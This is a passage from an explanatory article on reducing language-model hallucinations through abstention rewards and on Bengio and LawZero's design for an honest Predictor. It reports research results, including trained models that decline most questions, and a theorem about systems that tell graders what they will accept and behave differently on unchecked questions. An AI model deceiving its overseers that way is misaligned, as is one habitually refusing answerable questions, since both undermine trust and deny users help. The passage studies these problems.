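In each round of training, the model gives several answers to the same question, and the software makes those that score above the group's average more probable. Suppose one answer is wrong and another is "I don't know". If everything except a right answer scores −1, the two score the same and the model learns nothing from them. With the three-level reward, abstaining scores above the average and becomes more likely. If all the other answers are right, abstaining scores below the average and becomes less likely, so the model learns from its own successes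 which questions to attempt.

The table shows results on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the models had no documents to consult.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, right-or-wrong reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-level reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 30.6% | 48.1% | 21.3% |
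| Qwen2.5 7B, right-or-wrong reward | 35.3% | 64.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, three-level reward | 24.9% | 8.7% | 66.4% |

The right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention and increased the number of false answers, as expected from the incentive. The three-level reward reduced false answers by nearly two-thirds in Llama and by more than four-fifths in Qwen. The share of Llama's attempted answers that were right rose from 47% to 70%, so the models were not abstaining at random.

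Llama gave about 4 fewer right answers and 41 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than it did after right-or-wrong training. Qwen gave 10 fewer right answers and 56 fewer wrong ones. Qwen's change is an improvement if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. That is surely true of medical advice, but someone looking for ideas to check might prefer a model that guesses. On MuSiQue, a test that requires several reasoning steps, Qwen declined to answer 91% of the questions.

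The drawback was smaller when the models could use retrieved documents. Llama's false answers on CRAG fell from 43.5% to 19.4% of questions, while its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. It withheld an answer on 24% of questions, up from 7.7%.

Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining. If abstaining earns *r*, a model should answer only when 2*p* − 1 is greater than *r*, so these rewards correspond to confidence thresholds of 25% and 75%. With retrieved documents, Llama gave 26.9% wrong answers at the lower threshold and 15.8% at the higher one. They concluded that the neutral reward was best, but they measured success as right answers minus wrong ones, which is what the neutral reward trains a model to maximize. If each wrong answer lost three points, the model with the 75% threshold would score 3.1 per 100 questions and the neutral one −1.6.

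This kind of training fixes one confidence threshold for answering, so a developer has to decide in advance how cautious the model should be for every user. If the model states its confidence instead, each user can choose how cautious to be. Damani and colleagues compared their method with a version that gave the model half a point for abstaining. When they told the model trained that way to answer every question and state its confidence, its calibration error was 31 points, compared with 3 for the model trained with their method. The abstaining model had learned little more than roughly whether an answer's chance of being correct was above or below 50%.

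Training Llama on example answers worked worse than training it with rewards. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers raised its share of wrong answers from 44.5% to 71.1% when it answered CRAG questions without documents, much as Schulman had warned. In another version, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" if none of the samples was right. Llama then abstained on 91.3% of school mathematics problems and solved only 2.4%, compared with 84.6% under the three-level reward. Imitating abstention seems to have taught the model to decline habitually without teaching it to judge when it should.

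These models all still generate text one token at a time, so changing the reward can reduce false statements without the redesign LeCun calls for. However, the models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and every training question had a known answer. Researchers can't score a model this way on questions that nobody can settle.

Friedl (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proves that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback is always correct. Suppose one system reports what it believes and another reports whatever the person grading it will accept. If the grader is always right during training, the two systems can behave identically and earn the same rewards. They may differ only later, on a question the grader can't check. Correct feedback can still help by encouraging honesty.

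### "The Earth is flat" in Bengio's pipeline

Bengio wants a network to learn about claims that have no answer key by explaining why people made them. In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, software first rewrites a forum post such as "The Earth is flat" as a record that a certain user, on a certain forum and date, claimed that the Earth is flat. That record is true whether or not the claim is. The paper gives the example of the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth accelerates constantly upward at 9.8 m/s², which the pipeline would also record as something the society said.

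Established facts use a different format. The claim "The Earth is flat" can also appear in that format, but only as a latent variable.

A component called the Explainer then proposes latent statements that could account for the record. One of them must be that the claim itself is true. Others might be that the writer belongs to a group whose members share the belief, or that the writer was joking. A second component, the Predictor, estimates the probability of each statement. The statements are ordinary sentences, so people can read the explanation.

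The extra statements matter. Suppose a flat and a round Earth start out equally likely, and that the observed measurements are 1,000 times more probable if the Earth is round. The measurements lower the probability that it is flat to about 0.1%. Suppose also that a flat-Earth believer's post is 12.5% more probable if the Earth really is flat. One such post barely changes the result, but if the network treats every post as independent evidence, 59 of them bring the probability back to 50%. If it has instead inferred that the writers belong to a group that repeats the claim regardless of the evidence, further posts add almost nothing.

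After training, the Predictor should assign a probability close to zero to "The Earth is flat", but it may assign a high one to "The next post on this forum will say that the Earth is flat". In LawZero's example, the Predictor might assign 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. For harder questions, it can use the Explainer again. To judge a mathematical conjecture, for example, it could consider several possible proof sketches, estimate whether their steps hold and average the resulting probabilities.

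The relabelled data should contain everything an ordinary language model learns from. To predict the word after "The Earth is", one could ask for the probability that the writer continued with any phrase beginning with "flat", and do the same for other words. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect no fundamental loss of ability, though they base this on what the Predictor could represent, not on results from a trained system.

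The reward that Damani and colleagues used compares a confidence with a known right answer, but here no one can supply the right answer for most latent statements. The paper instead requires a loss that is zero only when all the Predictor's answers equal the posterior. Training would work partly by penalising inconsistent answers. If the Predictor gives "the Earth is flat" 10% and "the Earth is flat and the photographs from space are fake" 20%, training can penalise the error even if no one knows whether either statement is true.

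The loss must also not depend on what happens after the system answers, including whether the answer pleases users. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game to make the prediction come true. The Predictor may forecast the effects of its answers, but training must never favour an answer because of those effects.

### The argument for accuracy

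The case that this system would be accurate has four parts, which differ a good deal in how firmly the paper establishes them.

| Part of the argument | What it contributes | How far it is established |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Records that are true as written give the network a definite target, the posterior | A requirement on the data, with no completed procedure |
| Latent truths | Training favours facts that explain what people say over imitation of what they say | Assumed, with informal arguments |
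| Convergence | With enough data and computing power, the Predictor's answers approach the posterior | Assumed for the questions users ask, with a proposition about statements that the data settle |
| Caution | The Predictor is almost never confident where the posterior is not | Proved, if convergence holds |

The proof of caution compares the Predictor's probabilities with the posterior's. If the Predictor gives a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior gives it less than 90%, the two differ by more than five percentage points. Such cases must become rare if training eventually brings the difference below five points on nearly all questions. The same reasoning works for any other margin, and for statements to which the Predictor wrongly gives a probability near zero. The proof is valid, but most of the difficulty is in its assumption that training brings the two probabilities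 close together.

Another proposition concerns statements that the data settle as true or false. With enough data and computing power, the Predictor should sort these into true, false and unknown about as well as the ideal posterior would. The proof relies on the posterior being the only answer with zero loss. But being the unique best answer does not ensure that training will find it, and neural networks often end up with a worse one. The paper also assumes that the data contain enough information about the world and that at least one model the system can express is correct.

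Most interesting claims are never settled, so Bengio and colleagues add an argument about ranges. Whether the posterior for a claim lies between 20% and 40% is a mathematical question with a definite answer, even if the claim is about someone's secret intentions. If the Predictor's error is at most five points, any answer between 25% and 35% guarantees that the posterior is in that range. Developers would need to know how large the error is to use this guarantee, and Bengio and colleagues leave measuring it to future work.

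Even a perfect Predictor would only match the posterior, so it could give a false claim a high probability if the available evidence favoured that claim. The answer would still count as honest under this design, where honesty means reporting what the evidence supports, regardless of the effect on the listener.

### Where the argument could fail

The relabelling is the first practical obstacle. The paper specifies what it must achieve but gives no finished algorithm, and the boundary between facts and claims is not always clear. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among its factual statements. Yet the paper reserves observed facts for measurements, computations and proofs, and treats published scientific theories as claims people have made, though it lets the designers label some scientific statements as facts. Even a temperature reading usually reaches a training set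 because somebody reported it. If the software accepts too many reports as facts, the network must explain their errors as if they were true, but if it accepts too few, the network has little from which to learn what truth is.

Bengio and colleagues raise the objection that a network might not learn to use the factual format properly in fields where nobody observes the truth directly. A historian who wants to know whether a king ordered a murder, for example, has only testimony, not the measurements a physicist would have. The researchers reply that the Explainer must still include the truth of every claim, so the network is trained to estimate it in every field. They also expect the structure of language to carry the distinction between fact and claim into new subjects. Developers must test this expectation, as well as the researchers' assumption that training will favour one shared fact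 over many separate explanations.

Training with calibration rewards on HotpotQA calibrated the model well on that test but much less well on others. This gives some reason for concern about Bengio's proposal, though its method is different. Its training data would be far more varied, which might help, but in many fields the data would contain no right answers to check against.

Another objection is that some claims may have no truth value. "Red is the best colour" expresses a preference, and philosophers disagree about whether moral statements can be true. The pipeline can record that someone said torture is wrong without taking a position on whether moral statements can be true. This keeps a false claim out of the training data, but a user who asks whether torture is wrong still needs an answer. Bengio and colleagues accept that the system is not guaranteed to find moral truth, and limit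 their accuracy argument to claims with a definite answer.

Critics also doubt that a system can learn causes without acting, since competing causal theories can fit the same observations. The timing of events and records of other people's experiments settle many such cases. In the rest, a correct posterior would divide its probability among the competing explanations, which would represent the uncertainty accurately but might not be useful. To address the related worry that a passive system could not compete, Bengio and colleagues would let separate software search databases, run programs and gather information. The results would be relabelled in the same way before the Predictor used them.

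Publishing a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the system publishes a probability of zero, and each extra percentage point it publishes adds half a point to the risk. Publishing 10% would raise the risk to 15%, making the prediction wrong. Publishing 20% would raise the risk to exactly 20%. The design requires a number that, like this one, remains correct after publication. If several numbers qualify, separate software chooses among them by stated rules. If none does, the software can choose the number that comes closest to matching the resulting risk.

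The guarantees also describe what happens as data and computing power grow without limit. They give no rate of improvement, so they don't show how accurate a Predictor trained on a real budget would be. They weight questions by how often users ask them, so errors on a rare type of question, which could easily include obscure birthdays, barely affect the result. Bengio and colleagues answer that developers should allow wide margins and have the system abstain when its error may be large. That is sensible, but it again requires the system to detect when its estimates are poor.

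Finally, the readable explanations might not reveal everything the network has learned. The authors hope to limit this by making the stated reasons contribute to the prediction, so that a plausible but irrelevant explanation lowers accuracy, but they concede that some internal beliefs might not be expressible in words. Friedl's theorem is a reason not to infer honesty from good answers alone, though it does not directly refute the design, which is trained on more than feedback on answers.

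### The experiments that LawZero needs

The 2026 paper contains no experiments. The system was still being built, according to Be Giant's article *How to keep AI in check?* of 10 November 2026. Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

Bengio and colleagues suggest tests. Researchers could ask about the same claim twice, once as a fact and once as something a person said, and check that the answers differ where they should. They could reword or translate a statement and see whether its probability stays the same. They could also inspect the Explainer's proposals to see whether it explains people's claims with facts about the world or only with more facts about what people say.

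The full plan trains a language model from scratch, which is expensive. As a cheaper first step, the paper proposes further training a pretrained model on relabelled data with the new objective. For hallucination, the natural comparison would be with the same model trained on the Brier score. Both versions could be tested on true and false statements about rare facts, including some that appeared in the training data only as people's claims, never with a verified answer. If relabelling works as intended, its advantage should be largest on those claims, because Brier-score training has no verified answers to use for them.
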